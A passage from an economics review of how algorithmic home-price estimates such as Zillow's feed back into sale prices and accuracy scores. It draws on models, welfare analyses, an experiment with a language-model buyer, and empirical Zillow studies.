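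Informed users can still make prices less accurate. In the same example, a person who gives the estimate a weight of 0.35 reduces her own typical error from $10,000 to $8,000, so she is right to use it. But when everyone does this, the typical gap between sale price and true value grows from $4,100 to $5,500, because everyone shares the estimate's error and trading with one another cannot correct it. Prices would be most accurate if everyone gave the estimate a weight of about 0.08, but no one has a reason to rely on it so little.

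Malik and Manzoor describe a similar conflict over whether to display price estimates. Each seller would like the platform to hide the estimates of all other homes, so that it could learn from sales those estimates had not influenced, but no seller gains from hiding her own. If the errors in the estimates are independent across homes, hiding the others would improve her estimate very little. The conflict is serious only where the estimates of similar homes share errors.

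### Partial adoption

Many buyers and sellers never look at an estimate, or look and discount it. Malik and Manzoor represent this by multiplying the reliance rule by a number λ between 0 and 1, which roughly combines adoption and trust. Full reliance is then no longer an equilibrium, because reliance would be only λ even if the reported error were zero. Starting from zero, reliance settles as follows.

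| Adoption and trust λ | Reliance, k = 5 | Reliance, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 1 |

For the more accurate model (k = 2), the effect of the loop depends heavily on the level of adoption, λ. The loop adds little when λ is 0.4, but raising λ from 0.7 to 0.9 more than doubles reliance. A market could therefore look safe for years and then change quickly as the last sceptics adopt the model.

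Reliance in housing seems to be at the low end. Zillow's error for homes off the market is about 7 percent, and the lowest error reported for people's own valuations is 5.3 percent. If those figures were comparable, the rule would predict a reliance of at least 0.35, more than twice the average of 0.15 that Malik and Manzoor estimate. Either many people do not use the Zestimate, or they trust it less than its reported accuracy justifies. On these numbers k is about 2.6, so low trust may be keeping the market from full reliance.

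Regulators could also limit adoption by letting platforms show estimates only for homes whose owners agree. *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues, 2024) simulates this in an invented city of about a million homes. In the model, every home sells for the displayed estimate or what the owner knows it to be worth, whichever is higher, so errors in either direction push prices up. If the estimate is too high, the home sells at the estimate, and the neighbours conclude that their own homes have gained value. If it is too low, the home sells for more than the estimate, and the platform treats the difference as a rise in the location's value and raises its estimates nearby.

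Requiring consent interrupts only the first process, since neighbours do not react to estimates they cannot see. The platform still learns from every sale and misreads those where its estimate was too low. Silaghi and colleagues expect the restriction to remove at most half of the effect when errors are equally likely in either direction, and their simulations support this. The upward ratchet depends on their assumption of a lasting seller's market in which no home sells below its estimate. If some did, high and low errors would partly offset each other, as they do in Malik and Manzoor's model.

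### Loss of trust after visible failures

People may also notice when estimates are badly wrong. Malik and Manzoor expect that if homes in a neighbourhood stay overpriced for long enough, sellers who insist on the displayed estimate will find no buyers, and people will lose trust in the estimates and stop relying on them. Experts might notice sooner, since comparing supply and demand across neighbourhoods should reveal a 5 percent error that lasts one to three years. But Malik and Manzoor note that managers who dealt in securitised home loans did not see the US housing bubble of 2004 to 2006.

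Some evidence suggests that trust responds to the market. In *Human-Algorithm Interactions*, an earlier version of their Zillow study, Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) found no sign that a shock spread through the loop. They thought this was probably because the system had safeguards and users adjusted their confidence to market outcomes. Such users would notice a sudden shock more easily than a slow drift in tastes, because when reliance is high, the prices they see stay close to the estimates throughout.

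Trust can also collapse for reasons largely unrelated to the estimates. In November 2021, Zillow shut down its home-buying and resale business. According to Stanford's business school, the company wrote down $569 million, or about $30,000 for each home it held, after bidding more for standard homes than its own model predicted. *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) reports that people who see one AI system fail lose trust in others, and that they blame companies more if they overstated what their AI could do. A failure like Zillow's could therefore reduce reliance on the Zestimate even where it was accurate, while large errors elsewhere had no such effect.

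When trust collapses, the data improve for a time, because the next estimates are based on sales in which nobody relied on the old ones. The platform's reported error is then accurate, and people start to trust it again. With k = 2 and full adoption, reliance would be back above 0.8 within four rounds. Malik and Manzoor simulate such cycles of overconfidence and correction in two local markets, and find them mild where adoption is 40 percent and severe where it is 90 percent. Local markets go through the cycle at different times, so a study that covered a single year or averaged over a whole country could easily miss it.

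## When an accurate model leaves a market worse off

In Malik and Manzoor's model, when people rely fully on the platform's estimates, every home sells at its displayed estimate, so the platform's measured error is zero. Whether people are then worse off than they would be without a pricing model depends mainly on how well they priced homes on their own and how much they dislike risk.

### Disagreement and common error

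A displayed estimate replaces disagreement, much of which the market would have corrected, with an error common to everyone, which it cannot correct. Malik and Manzoor write the average squared gap between sale price and true value as

price error = δ × (1 − α)² × private valuation error + α² × true error

The first term is the disagreement that the market leaves uncorrected, and the second is the common error. With no reliance, the price error is δ (one sixth) times the private valuation error. With full reliance, it equals the true error. Full reliance therefore makes prices less accurate unless the true error is less than one sixth of the private valuation error.

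In the earlier example of an owner choosing a list price, the best offer each month lay between $392,000 and $416,000, and owners guessed its average as $380,000, $404,000 or $428,000. Those guesses are typically off by $19,600. For prices to stay as accurate as they were, the model's typical error would have to be below $8,000, or below $5,700 if δ is one twelfth, as the example's numbers imply. A model with a typical error of $15,000 is better than any one person's guess, so each person improves her own valuation by switching to it, but prices become less accurate if everyone switches.

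### What sellers gain and lose

Inaccurate prices do not lower a seller's average payoff, since errors raise the price as often as they lower it. Less disagreement raises the average payoff, because fewer owners list at the wrong price and wait. Malik and Manzoor derive

average payoff = μ − Γ × (1 − α) × s

where μ is the average best offer, s is the typical private error (the square root of the private valuation error), and Γ is what each dollar of s costs the average seller.

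In the example, a month on the market costs $6,000. The owner with the low guess sells in the first month for $392,000 and keeps $386,000. The other two find no buyer in the first month, then ask $404,000 and need two more months on average, so they also keep an average of $386,000. Disagreement costs $18,000 compared with the average best offer of $404,000, so Γ is 18,000/19,600, or 0.92. The formula is exact only at this ratio of monthly cost to the spread of offers, where the owner with the low guess always sells in the first month and the others never do.

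A risk-neutral seller, who cares only about her average payoff, therefore gains from every increase in reliance. This holds as long as Γ is positive, which according to Malik and Manzoor requires waiting to cost more than 4 percent of s per month, or about $800 here. They leave out the case where waiting costs less, in which sellers would benefit from disagreement because they could hold out for an unusually keen buyer.

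For sellers who dislike risk, they subtract a/2 times the standard deviation of the payoff, where a is the seller's risk aversion. The variance of the payoff is

Ω × (1 − α)² × private valuation error + α² × true error

Ω is the variance of payoffs without a model, as a share of the private valuation error. The paper gives no number for Ω, but we can calculate it for the example. The payoffs of the two owners who wait depend on how many months they need. The standard deviation of payoffs across all three owners is about $6,900, so Ω is one eighth.

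Sellers are then worse off at full reliance than with no model if

true error / private valuation error > (√Ω + 2Γ/a)² − δQ/N

N is the number of sales in a round, and Q is the number of groups the platform sorts homes into. The sign error discussed earlier also affects the last term, but with 25 sales per group that term is only 0.007, so we can ignore it. For a = 2, the right-hand side is (0.354 + 0.919)², or 1.62. Full reliance is the only equilibrium if the same ratio is below 4 − δ − δQ/N, or about 3.83. When the ratio is between 1.62 and 3.83, sellers end up at full reliance and are worse off as a result. This range corresponds to a typical model error of $24,900 to $38,300.

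An error smaller than that does not harm sellers, and with a larger error, reliance can settle below 1. With a typical error of $45,000, reliance settles at 0.24, and sellers with a = 2 are about $800 worse off than without a model. Cutting the error to $30,000 raises reliance to 1 and the loss to $5,100. If reliance were 0.15, about the average on Zillow, the $30,000 model would instead leave the same sellers $2,200 better off.

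### Two problems with the payoff result

Malik and Manzoor describe their sellers as having constant absolute risk aversion, with utility 1 − e^(−aπ) from a payoff π. If payoffs follow a normal distribution, this utility implies a penalty of a/2 times the variance. They use the standard deviation instead, which makes sellers extremely cautious. With a = 2, a seller would pay $20,000 to escape a coin toss that wins or loses her $20,000, so she might as well accept the worst result for certain. With the variance, the condition for a loss becomes

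true error / private valuation error > Ω + 2Γ/(a × s)

and a now has to be a small number, because its unit is one over dollars.

The other problem works in the opposite direction, because the formula overstates the gain from full reliance. It gives the average seller $404,000 at full reliance, although homes in the example sell for $400,000 on average. It also lets the monthly cost fall to zero as disagreement disappears, but an owner has to keep her home ready for visits whether or not people agree about its price. If she sells at the estimate after one month, she keeps $394,000 on average. Her gain from full reliance is then $8,000 instead of $18,000, so a smaller risk can cancel it.

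| Penalty for risk | Payment to avoid a risk with a standard deviation of $20,000 | Typical model error above which sellers lose, gain of $18,000 | The same, gain of $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, a = 1 | $10,000 | $42,900 | $22,900 |
| Standard deviation, a = 2 | $20,000 | $24,900 | $14,900 |
| Variance, a = 0.000005 | $1,000 | $85,100 | $57,000 |
| Variance, a = 0.000025 | $5,000 | $38,600 | $26,200 |

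Full reliance is the unique equilibrium only when errors are below $38,300. With the variance penalty and the smaller gain, sellers can lose in that range if they would pay more than about $2,250 to avoid a risk with a standard deviation of $20,000. Some households with most of their savings in one home probably would. The result therefore still holds after both corrections, but only if sellers are fairly cautious. If similar homes share an estimate, the true error at full reliance keeps growing, so even slight caution is eventually enough.

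A company that sells hundreds of homes is nearly indifferent to the risk, because independent errors average out across its sales. Malik and Manzoor expect full reliance to favour sellers who are impatient, indifferent to risk and good at pricing. They call this prediction loosely consistent with the arrival of large investors and of companies that buy homes to resell them. The resellers made 1 percent of US home purchases in 2019, and large investors made 18 percent in the third quarter of 2021.

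### From sellers' payoffs to social surplus

These payoffs leave out the buyer, who gains whatever a pricing error costs the seller. But the seller's savings from a shorter wait do not come at the buyer's expense. Without a model, the three owners spend $6,000, $18,000 and $18,000 on waiting, an average of $14,000. At full reliance, each spends $6,000. If the homes went to equally keen buyers, social surplus would rise by an average of $8,000 a sale, even if the model's errors left cautious sellers worse off.

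A loss in dollars would have to come from homes going to people who want them less. Malik and Manzoor attribute the spread in buyers' offers to real differences in what buyers want. But when buyers rely fully on the displayed estimate, they all value the home at that amount, so the buyer who wants it most no longer outbids the others.

The example shows how large this effect would have to be. An owner who asks $404,000 sells only to buyers who would pay at least that much, and they value the home at $410,000 on average. The owner with the low guess sells to the buyer with the best offer in the first month, who values it at $404,000 on average. The average across the three owners is $408,000, and subtracting the average waiting cost of $14,000 leaves $394,000. At full reliance, the average waiting cost is $6,000, so the market loses surplus if the buyers value the homes at less than $400,000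 on average. We can't determine from the model whether they do, since it includes only the best offer each month and not the other people who might get the home.

Counting risk changes the sum, because the buyer and seller both bear the uncertainty about the price, and one person's dislike of risk does not offset the other's. A household that sells one home and buys another faces an error in each price. The errors cancel if both estimates are too high by the same amount, but independent errors add to the household's risk. Shared errors, which do the most damage to prices, may therefore do less harm to people who move within a neighbourhood than to first-time buyers or people leaving the area.

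The proof also leaves out owners who don't list their homes because the estimate is low. Inferring a loss of market surplus from cautious sellers' losses therefore requires assumptions about buyers and unlisted homes that the model does not contain.

### Public information and private judgement

Economists studied a similar problem before websites published home values. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) ask when an announcement that everyone hears, such as a central bank's forecast, can leave people worse off. In their model, each person wants her action to be close to both the unknown state of the economy and the actions of others, with a weight r between 0 and 1 on matching others. She has a private signal of the state with precision B and hears a public one with precision A, where precision is one over the variance of a signal's error.

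A person who cared only about the true state would give the public signal a weight of A/(A + B). In equilibrium, people give it

A / (A + (1 − r) × B)

which is more, because the public signal also helps them guess what others will do. Nobody misjudges the signal's accuracy. Being closer to the crowd than others are wins a prize at the others' expense, so for society as a whole only the distance from the true state matters.

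The table shows the result for r = 0.75 and private signals that are typically off by 10.

| Typical error of the public signal | Weight people give it | Best weight for society | Average squared error of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 128 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 133 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 125 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 68 |

People would be better off without the public signal unless its typical error is below about 14. Reducing the error from 40 to 30 makes them worse off, because they follow the signal more closely while it is still inaccurate.

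Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment with the same main title, replies that more public information is good "except in very special circumstances". The equilibrium weights show how special they are. Making the public signal more precise does harm only if

A < (1 − r) × (2r − 1) × B

The right-hand side is never more than B/8, so the condition holds only if the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as a private one and people care more about matching each other than about matching the true state. The public signal is worse than none at all under a weaker condition, A < (2r − 1) × B. But Svensson points out that if the two signals are equally precise, people are better off with the public signal than without it. In their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accept that the debate is now about the size of the effect.

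A home buyer has some reason to care what others believe, because she may have to resell. She might therefore give weight to a Zestimate she thinks is wrong. Malik and Manzoor's rule for reliance doesn't include this motive. Under their rule, people follow the estimate too closely because they trust its reported accuracy. With the resale motive, people would follow it too closely even if they knew its true error. However, an estimate is unlikely to meet Svensson's condition for a small improvement in accuracy to do harm, which is that its typical error be at least 2.8 times that of people's own valuations. Zillow's error of about 7 percent for homes off the market is only 1.4 times the lowest error that surveys report for people's own valuations.

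The verdict also depends on whether disagreement is harmful in itself. Suppose being far from others hurts everyone, instead of being a contest with winners and losers. Each person's best action stays the same, so the weights in the table do not change. But with r = 0.75, a public signal that is typically off by 20 now lowers the average loss from 175 to 69, whereas in the original version it raised the loss from 100 to 125. *More on Social Value of Information*, Bassetto's (2024) lecture slides on a paper by Angeletos and Pavan, makes the general point that models can predict identical private behaviour but imply different welfare effects. Measuring how much buyers rely on a Zestimate therefore cannot settle whether they are better off with it. In housing, disagreement does cause a real loss, the months of waiting, which favours the more optimistic version.

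### Public information and what prices reveal

An announcement can also reduce what people learn from prices. Morris and Shin (2005) describe a central bank that steers the market's beliefs and also looks to the market for guidance. The better it steers those beliefs, the more it will see "merely its own reflection". This would not be a problem if the bank already knew everything, because it would have nothing to learn from prices.

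Suppose, for example, that people's own valuations are typically off by $10,000, and average sale prices also contain unrelated noise of $5,000, perhaps from rushed sales. A builder can infer what homes are worth from these prices with a typical error of $5,000. Now a website publishes an estimate that is typically off by $20,000, and people give it a weight of 0.2, which is correct for its accuracy. Their own judgement now has a weight of only 0.8 in the price. To recover the true value, the builder subtracts the estimate's share and divides the rest by 0.8, which increases the noise to $6,250. Even after she combines the result with the estimate, her typical error is about $6,000.

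The traders are better informed than before, with typical errors of $8,900 instead of $10,000. The builder, who learns from their prices, is worse informed, and so is a platform that trains its next model on those prices. This happens even though nobody in the example trusts the estimate too much or wants to match the crowd. In Shimao's simulations, prices similarly became less informative when investors switched to better algorithms. The surplus at stake comes from decisions outside the trade, such as where to build, so a study of buyers and sellers alone would miss it.

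### Accurate forecasts with different outcomes

In the housing model, a home has a true value whatever the platform displays. Some forecasts have no such benchmark, because people's actions depend on what they expect others to do. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies forecasts of whether people will contribute to a common goal, such as containing a pandemic. If too few members of a group contribute, everyone in it may lose what they have.

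Suppose three people have $100 each and contributing costs $20. Unless at least two contribute, everyone has a 40 percent chance of losing all her money. Someone who trusts the forecast contributes only if she expects exactly one of the others to do so, because her contribution changes the risk only in that case.

If the forecast is that Ann and Beth will contribute and Cara will not, all three do as predicted. Ann and Beth keep $80 each and Cara keeps $100, for a total of $260. If the forecast is that nobody will contribute, nobody does, since one contribution alone would be wasted. The three then expect to keep $60 each, or $180 in total. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, so they get the same accuracy score, even though the first leaves people $80 better off in total.

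Retraining usually ends at the worse forecast. If the first forecast is that all three will contribute, each thinks the others have done enough, and nobody contributes. The retrained model then predicts that nobody will contribute, and that forecast stays correct. Góis and colleagues prove that, in a single group whose members fully trust the forecast, retraining settles within two steps, and the probability of ending with no contributions approaches 1 as the group grows. With 100 people of whom 50 must contribute, retraining leads to enough contributions only if the first forecast is exactly 50 contributors. If all first forecasts from 0 to 100 are equally likely, the chance of this is 1 in 101.

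Sometimes no accurate forecast leads to success. Suppose Ann and Beth share one project, Beth and Cara share another, and all three share a third. Each project needs two contributors, so all the projects succeed only if all three people contribute. But if Beth expects both of the others to contribute, she keeps her money. A forecast that Ann and Beth will contribute and Cara will not gets everyone to contribute, but only because its error about Cara makes Beth think she is needed.

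People would eventually stop trusting a forecaster who misled them, so Góis and colleagues also let trust depend on past accuracy. In simulated networks of 20 people, forecasters trained for accuracy produced very little cooperation unless a group needed only 20 or 30 percent of its members to contribute. Forecasters trained for welfare did better but were less accurate. This training used full knowledge of how people decide, which a real forecaster would not have.

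Most pricing errors shift surplus from one party to another, but when everyone fails to contribute, the surplus is lost and nobody gains it. The closest parallel in housing would be owners who keep their homes off the market because they expect few buyers, while buyers stay away because they expect few homes. A forecast of few sales could then be accurate and still reduce surplus, but price estimates do not forecast the number of sales.

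### AI buyers and sellers who adapt

A model can also score well on a fixed set of offers but do badly once sellers change them. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) tests this in an artificial market where two sellers offer subscriptions and an AI model chooses between them or buys nothing. The contracts have monthly charges, usage fees, free allowances and credits. Each seller adds a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and describes its terms in one of three ways: plainly, with the clauses reordered, or in annual and per-100-unit figures that the buyer has to convert. The wording never changes what the customer would pay.

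The buyer is Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, tested in several set-ups. In the standard one, it reads the contracts and chooses between them. With a calculator, it writes a formula for each contract's total price, and a program computes the totals and picks the better offer. With disclosure, it receives the correct totals but makes the choice itself. Ning ran each set-up on 48 scenarios with all 81 combinations of the sellers' actions, in both orders of presentation, which gave 7,776 decisions per set-up.

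To find out what sellers would do, Ning calculated their profits from these decisions and looked for correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, both sellers' actions are drawn at random in such a way that neither seller would gain by departing from the action drawn for it. The equilibrium figures below are for the correlated equilibrium that is worst for consumers, in the simulation's units of money.

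| | Standard, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | Calculator | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best offer chosen | 57.9% | 84.0% | 68.6% |
| Consumer surplus, all offers equally common | 15.3 | 31.9 | 26.9 |
| Consumer surplus in equilibrium | −1.1 | 32.9 | 53.1 |
| Sellers' profit in equilibrium | 53.3 | 49.4 | 34.9 |
| Total surplus in equilibrium | 52.2 | 82.3 | 88.0 |

The small cost of computing is deducted in the equilibrium rows but not in the second row. The calculator does better than disclosure on the fixed set of offers but worse once sellers respond. The reversal comes from differences in which offers produce mistakes and whether sellers profit from making such offers. The size of the mistakes doesn't explain it, because the calculator's mistakes cost less on average, 8.2 compared with 13.2 for disclosure.

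In one scenario, the contracts cost 166.8 and 288 for services worth 288 and 348, but the calculator's formulas left out some charges and gave totals of 129 and 162. The program correctly compared the contracts using these totals and chose the second, which left the buyer with a surplus of 60 instead of 121.2.

Sellers can exploit such errors. In a training set of 32 scenarios, both sellers facing the calculator added 4 a month and reordered their clauses, while both facing disclosure added nothing. Across all 48 scenarios, if its rival adds 4 and reorders its clauses, a seller facing the calculator earns 28.2 by doing the same. Its profit would fall to 17.7 with plain wording, or to 20.4 if it dropped the markup but kept the reordered clauses. With disclosure and plain wording, dropping the markup raises the seller's profit from 31.9 to 34.2.

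Most of the 20.1 that consumers gain from disclosure is money that would otherwise have gone to sellers. Disclosure raises total surplus by only 5.6, before subtracting the cost of checking the totals. If checking cost more than 5.6 per decision, disclosure would still benefit consumers who didn't pay for the checking, but the market as a whole would lose.

The comparison is also uncertain. When Ning fixed the sellers' behaviour using the 32 training scenarios and tested it on the other 16, consumers were better off with disclosure by 25.5 (95 percent interval 10.7 to 42.1). When Ning instead resampled the scenarios and recalculated the equilibria each time, the difference ranged from −13.3 to 33.8. No real sellers took part. The lowest available markup was zero, so a wider choice of prices could change the result.

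A smaller test with 12 scenarios shows more clearly that a more accurate buyer can end up with less surplus. The standard buyer with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning chose the best offer 86.9 percent of the time, more often than the calculator (82.4 percent) or disclosure (61.4 percent). But its consumer surplus in the worst equilibrium was −4.3, compared with 18.1 for the calculator and 32.9 for disclosure. Sellers can profit from some of the mistakes this buyer still makes, and the worst equilibrium is full of offers that lead to them.

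### What a loss requires

In all these cases, people respond to a model or a signal, and its accuracy score leaves out the losses their response causes. A housing platform's estimates look more accurate than they are because the platform judges them against prices that the estimates have moved. An AI buyer's score can be correct for the offers in the test but still be a poor guide, because sellers would choose other offers.

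Retraining leads the housing market to rely fully on the model's estimates, and it leads the group whose cooperation is being forecast to failure. The losses in the public-information results and the AI-buyer market occur without retraining, so a platform would not prevent them by stopping it. Losses can also occur when people are not naive. Malik and Manzoor's sellers trust a misleading accuracy figure, but Morris and Shin's agents incur losses even though they know exactly how accurate each signal is.

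| Setting | Who responds, and to what | Main cost | What if the model made no errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing estimates | Buyers and sellers, to an estimate they trust too much | Risk, and perhaps misallocated homes | Prices would equal true values |
| Public signals | People who want to match each other, to a signal they all receive | Actions further from the true state | Actions would match the true state |
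| Forecasts of cooperation | Group members, to a forecast of what others will do | Failure to reach the common goal | The group could still fail |
| AI buyers | Sellers, to the buyer's mistakes | Higher prices, and some wasted surplus | Sellers would gain nothing from confusing terms |

The last column shows how forecasts of cooperation differ from the rest. A model that always displayed a home's true value would leave prices correct and save people time, so the danger there comes from errors that the platform's score doesn't detect. When a group is deciding whether to contribute, the true answer depends on the forecast itself, and even a forecaster that is never wrong can bring about the worst outcome.

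## What data from the housing market show

How much harm feedback can do depends on how closely people follow displayed estimates and how much of their response reaches the next round. Three research teams have measured parts of this on Zillow. Two tracked Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, and the third tracked only Pittsburgh. Most of the data come from 2019 and 2020, so the results describe an older Zestimate than today's.

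### Algorithm updates as natural experiments

To measure the Zestimate's influence, researchers need estimates that change for reasons unrelated to the homes. Zillow produces such changes when it revises its algorithm. Malik and Manzoor give the example of a Boston home that Zillow valued at $122,000 on January 1, 2020. A month later, Zillow updated the algorithm and recalculated the home's past estimates, raising its January 1 estimate to $148,000. If the second figure is closer to the truth, anyone who looked up the home in January saw an estimate about 18 percent too low.

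Malik and Manzoor used 25 snapshots of Zillow's pages, taken about two weeks apart between February 2019 and March 2020. For each home that came up for sale, they compared the estimate displayed at the time with the recalculated estimate for the same date. They then matched homes whose displayed estimate was more than 1 percent too high with homes whose displayed estimate was more than 1 percent too low, using the recalculated estimate and features such as floor area and age. After matching, the displayed estimates averaged 7.1 percent too high in the first group and 7.1 percent too low in the second, a gap of 14.2 percentage points.

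In 2,414 sales, homes in the group with the high estimates sold for 2.22 percent more, which gives the reliance of about 0.15 used in the earlier examples. The standard error of the price difference implies a 95 percent interval for reliance of roughly 0.07 to 0.24.

Reliance also seems to be higher for cheap homes. The price difference was 7.5 percent for homes worth around $50,000 and 1.4 percent for those worth around $500,000. Malik and Manzoor get their range of 0.1 to 0.5 from these two figures. Both figures come from one line fitted across all the sales, which is a rough guide at best, because extending it to homes worth much more than about $800,000 would imply that a higher estimate lowers the price.

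The method uses the newer estimate as a stand-in for true value, which can mislead if the older estimate reflected something that the newer one left out. Suppose the two have unrelated errors, and the newer one's errors are typically half as large. The best guess at a home's value then gives the older estimate a weight of one fifth. Even if nobody had ever looked at Zillow, homes with old estimates 14.2 points higher would sell for about 2.8 percent more than others with the same new estimate, which is a larger difference than Malik and Manzoor found.

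They deal with this by assuming that Zillow's algorithm uses only features shown on its public pages, so an analyst can adjust for everything the algorithm uses. When they add more than 50 controls for home features, the price difference stays about the same, at 2.4 percent. This suggests that the visible features don't explain the difference, but it can't rule out that the algorithm uses others.

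They also assume that the recalculated estimates do not draw on later events. If a recalculated estimate reflected the home's eventual sale price, adjusting for it would hide some of people's reliance. Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?* supports this assumption, stating that a sale in 2019, for example, cannot influence a Zestimate for 2018.

Studies without such snapshots have a more basic problem, because the Zestimates they use may not be the ones people saw. *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source* (Yu, 2020) used a far larger sample, 120,482 homes sold between May 2017 and May 2019. According to Fu and colleagues, it found that Zestimates raise sale prices and that people rely on them more when other information is hard to process. But Fu and colleagues warn that earlier studies largely took their Zestimates from Zillow's history chart, where recalculated figures can replace the originals.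 For the Boston home, the chart would show $148,000 on a day when the website showed $122,000.

### From sale prices back to estimates

To study the other half of the loop, Malik and Manzoor followed 1,346 homes in the Pittsburgh area. Zillow listed four or five sales of comparable homes beside each one, nearly always within 2 kilometres and from the past 12 months. Two similar neighbouring homes may have the same comparable sales until a new sale falls just inside the boundary for one and just outside it for the other. If their Zestimates then diverge, the new sale is the likely reason.

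| Average rise in comparable sale prices | Rise in the Zestimate | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.83 |
| 6.7% | 4.4% | 0.66 |
| 11.5% | 8.6% | 0.75 |

With four or five comparable sales, a $10,000 increase in the price of one raises the average by $2,000 to $2,500. At these pass-through rates, the Zestimate would rise by about $1,300 to $2,100. Malik and Manzoor's figure of "$2,000 or more" is therefore at the top of the range their results imply.

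The loop also starts before a home sells. Fu and colleagues found that Zestimates move towards the list price as soon as a home goes on the market. In the 2022 version of their study, they also report that a listed home can affect as many as 150 others, while an unlisted one serves as a comparable for only a handful. A mistaken asking price can therefore affect other homes' estimates even if no one pays it.

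### List prices in the second study

Fu and colleagues recorded data on about 800,000 homes roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021, and their main sample has 38,491 listings. They used Zillow's algorithm updates of April, June and October 2019, and looked at how each update changed the value the algorithm gave to particular features, rather than at the jump in each home's own estimate.

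Suppose Zillow updates its algorithm to give more weight to a third bathroom. The Zestimates of all three-bathroom homes then rise within a few days. Sellers are unlikely to change how much they value a third bathroom in the same few days, so if list prices for these homes also jump, the Zestimate is probably the cause.

Across 17,364 listings from 2019, a 1 percent higher Zestimate before listing led to a 0.733 percent higher list price. The effect was similar for houses and condominiums. It fell to 0.579 percent when Fu and colleagues kept only listings from about a month before and after each update.

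The effect on sale prices was much smaller. Among homes with the same list price, a Zestimate 1 percent higher led to a sale price 0.081 percent higher. This figure comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas does not require sellers to disclose prices. Its 95 percent interval runs from just above zero to 0.16 percent. Without the June update, which Zillow announced but which does not appear in the history charts, the estimate is 0.054 percent and is not distinguishable from zero.

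The 2022 version instead used changes in a home's Zestimate that came from comparables in other neighbourhoods. These comparables rarely appear on the home's page, so the seller probably doesn't know about them. Fu and colleagues estimated a list-price response of 0.66, close to their later figure. With the list price held fixed, they estimated a sale-price response of 0.26, three times the later figure.

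### Why the two studies disagree

Malik and Manzoor also looked at list prices, which differed by only 1.4 percent between their two groups. That is a response of 0.10, compared with 0.73 in the other study. But the two studies have very similar findings about what happens after listing.

| Response to an estimate 1 percent higher | Malik and Manzoor | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| List price | 0.10% | 0.73% |
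| Sale price, at a given list price | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Sale price in total | 0.15% | about 0.8% |

The last figure is the total calculated earlier from Fu and colleagues' separate estimates, assuming that a higher list price raises the sale price by nearly as much. If the list-price response in their study were 0.10 instead of 0.73, the same calculation would give about 0.18, close to Malik and Manzoor's total. Nearly all of the difference between the two estimates of reliance therefore comes from different estimates of how sellers set list prices.

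The timing of the Zestimates may explain part of it. Fu and colleagues used the last Zestimate recorded before listing, which the seller could have consulted. Malik and Manzoor used the Zestimate from the time of listing, which may already reflect the list price. The averages in the two papers suggest that it often did. In Fu and colleagues' data, the average Zestimate was 6 to 12 percent below the average list price before listing, depending on the city, but only 0.5 to 3.4 percent below it afterwards. In Malik and Manzoor's sample, it was 1.1 percent below.

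If the recalculated estimate already reflected part of the list price, adjusting for that estimate would remove some of the effect being measured. In Fu and colleagues' simulation, a home's Zestimate rises by 0.565 points for each 1-point rise in its list price. At that rate, a true response of 0.73 would appear as about 0.54, so this bias alone can't explain a result as low as 0.10.

The studies may also have measured responses to different kinds of error. Malik and Manzoor matched homes on their features, so their comparison isolates errors specific to one home. A seller whose estimate is too high can see that similar homes nearby have lower ones. In Fu and colleagues' design, the estimates of all homes with the same features move together, so the neighbours' estimates make a mistaken one look right. Sellers could reasonably follow these shared errors more closely, and shared errors are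 the ones that last. The 2022 result counts somewhat against this explanation, because it relied on distant comparables and still gave a response of 0.66. But neighbouring homes may have shared some of those comparables.

A third possibility is that the higher figure includes some intrinsic shift. If buyers came to value gardens more during 2019, and an update to the algorithm reflected that change, list prices and Zestimates would both rise for homes with gardens. Fu and colleagues' method would treat the rise in list prices as a response to the Zestimate. Tastes have less time to change in a shorter window, so the drop from 0.733 to 0.579 fits this account, though even the lower figure is nearly six times Malik and Manzoor's.

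Reliance also depends on how much of an inflated list price buyers end up paying. Homes with higher list prices sold for more in Fu and colleagues' data, but many of them were probably better homes in ways the data did not record. A list price that is too high only because of a mistaken estimate may put buyers off until the seller reduces it. If such a mistake had no effect on the final price, reliance in their study would be only about 0.1. The data therefore leave a wide range of possible reliance for shared errors, from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the harm in the one-group model differs greatly between those values.

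### Whether disturbances last

An error in the estimates for a group of homes shrinks twice in each round, first because people only partly follow the estimates, and then because the next estimates only partly follow sale prices. The share of the error that remains after a round is reliance multiplied by pass-through.

| Reliance | Share surviving, pass-through 0.66 | Share surviving, pass-through 0.83 | Rounds until less than a tenth remains, pass-through 0.83 |
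|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 6 |

All the shares are below one, so a single shock dies out whichever study is right, but the studies differ on how long that takes. If a round lasts a year, as Malik and Manzoor suggest, an error could take six years to fade at the highest reliance. Fu and colleagues' simulation replaces the estimates every week, so a 20 percent error took only about 60 weeks to disappear. When they instead raised one week's sale prices by 20 percent, prices returned to normal after about 20 weeks. The real algorithm uses sales from a longer period, so a brief shock would have less effect at first but would stay in the data longer.

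Fu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the real market, using the US declaration of a COVID-19 emergency on March 13, 2020 as the shock. They studied homes that were listed in the four weeks before the declaration but had no buyer until after it. The list prices predated the shock, so an unusual ratio of sale price to list price should reflect a sudden change in demand. They adjusted the ratio for features of the home and the zip code and subtracted the corresponding figure for 2019. This was meant to isolate the accidental part of the shock from lasting changes such as a new taste for space.

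Zip codes with an accidental rise of more than 1 percent formed one group, and those with an accidental fall of more than 1 percent formed the other. If feedback sustained these accidental changes, the gap between the groups should have persisted or grown among homes listed later.

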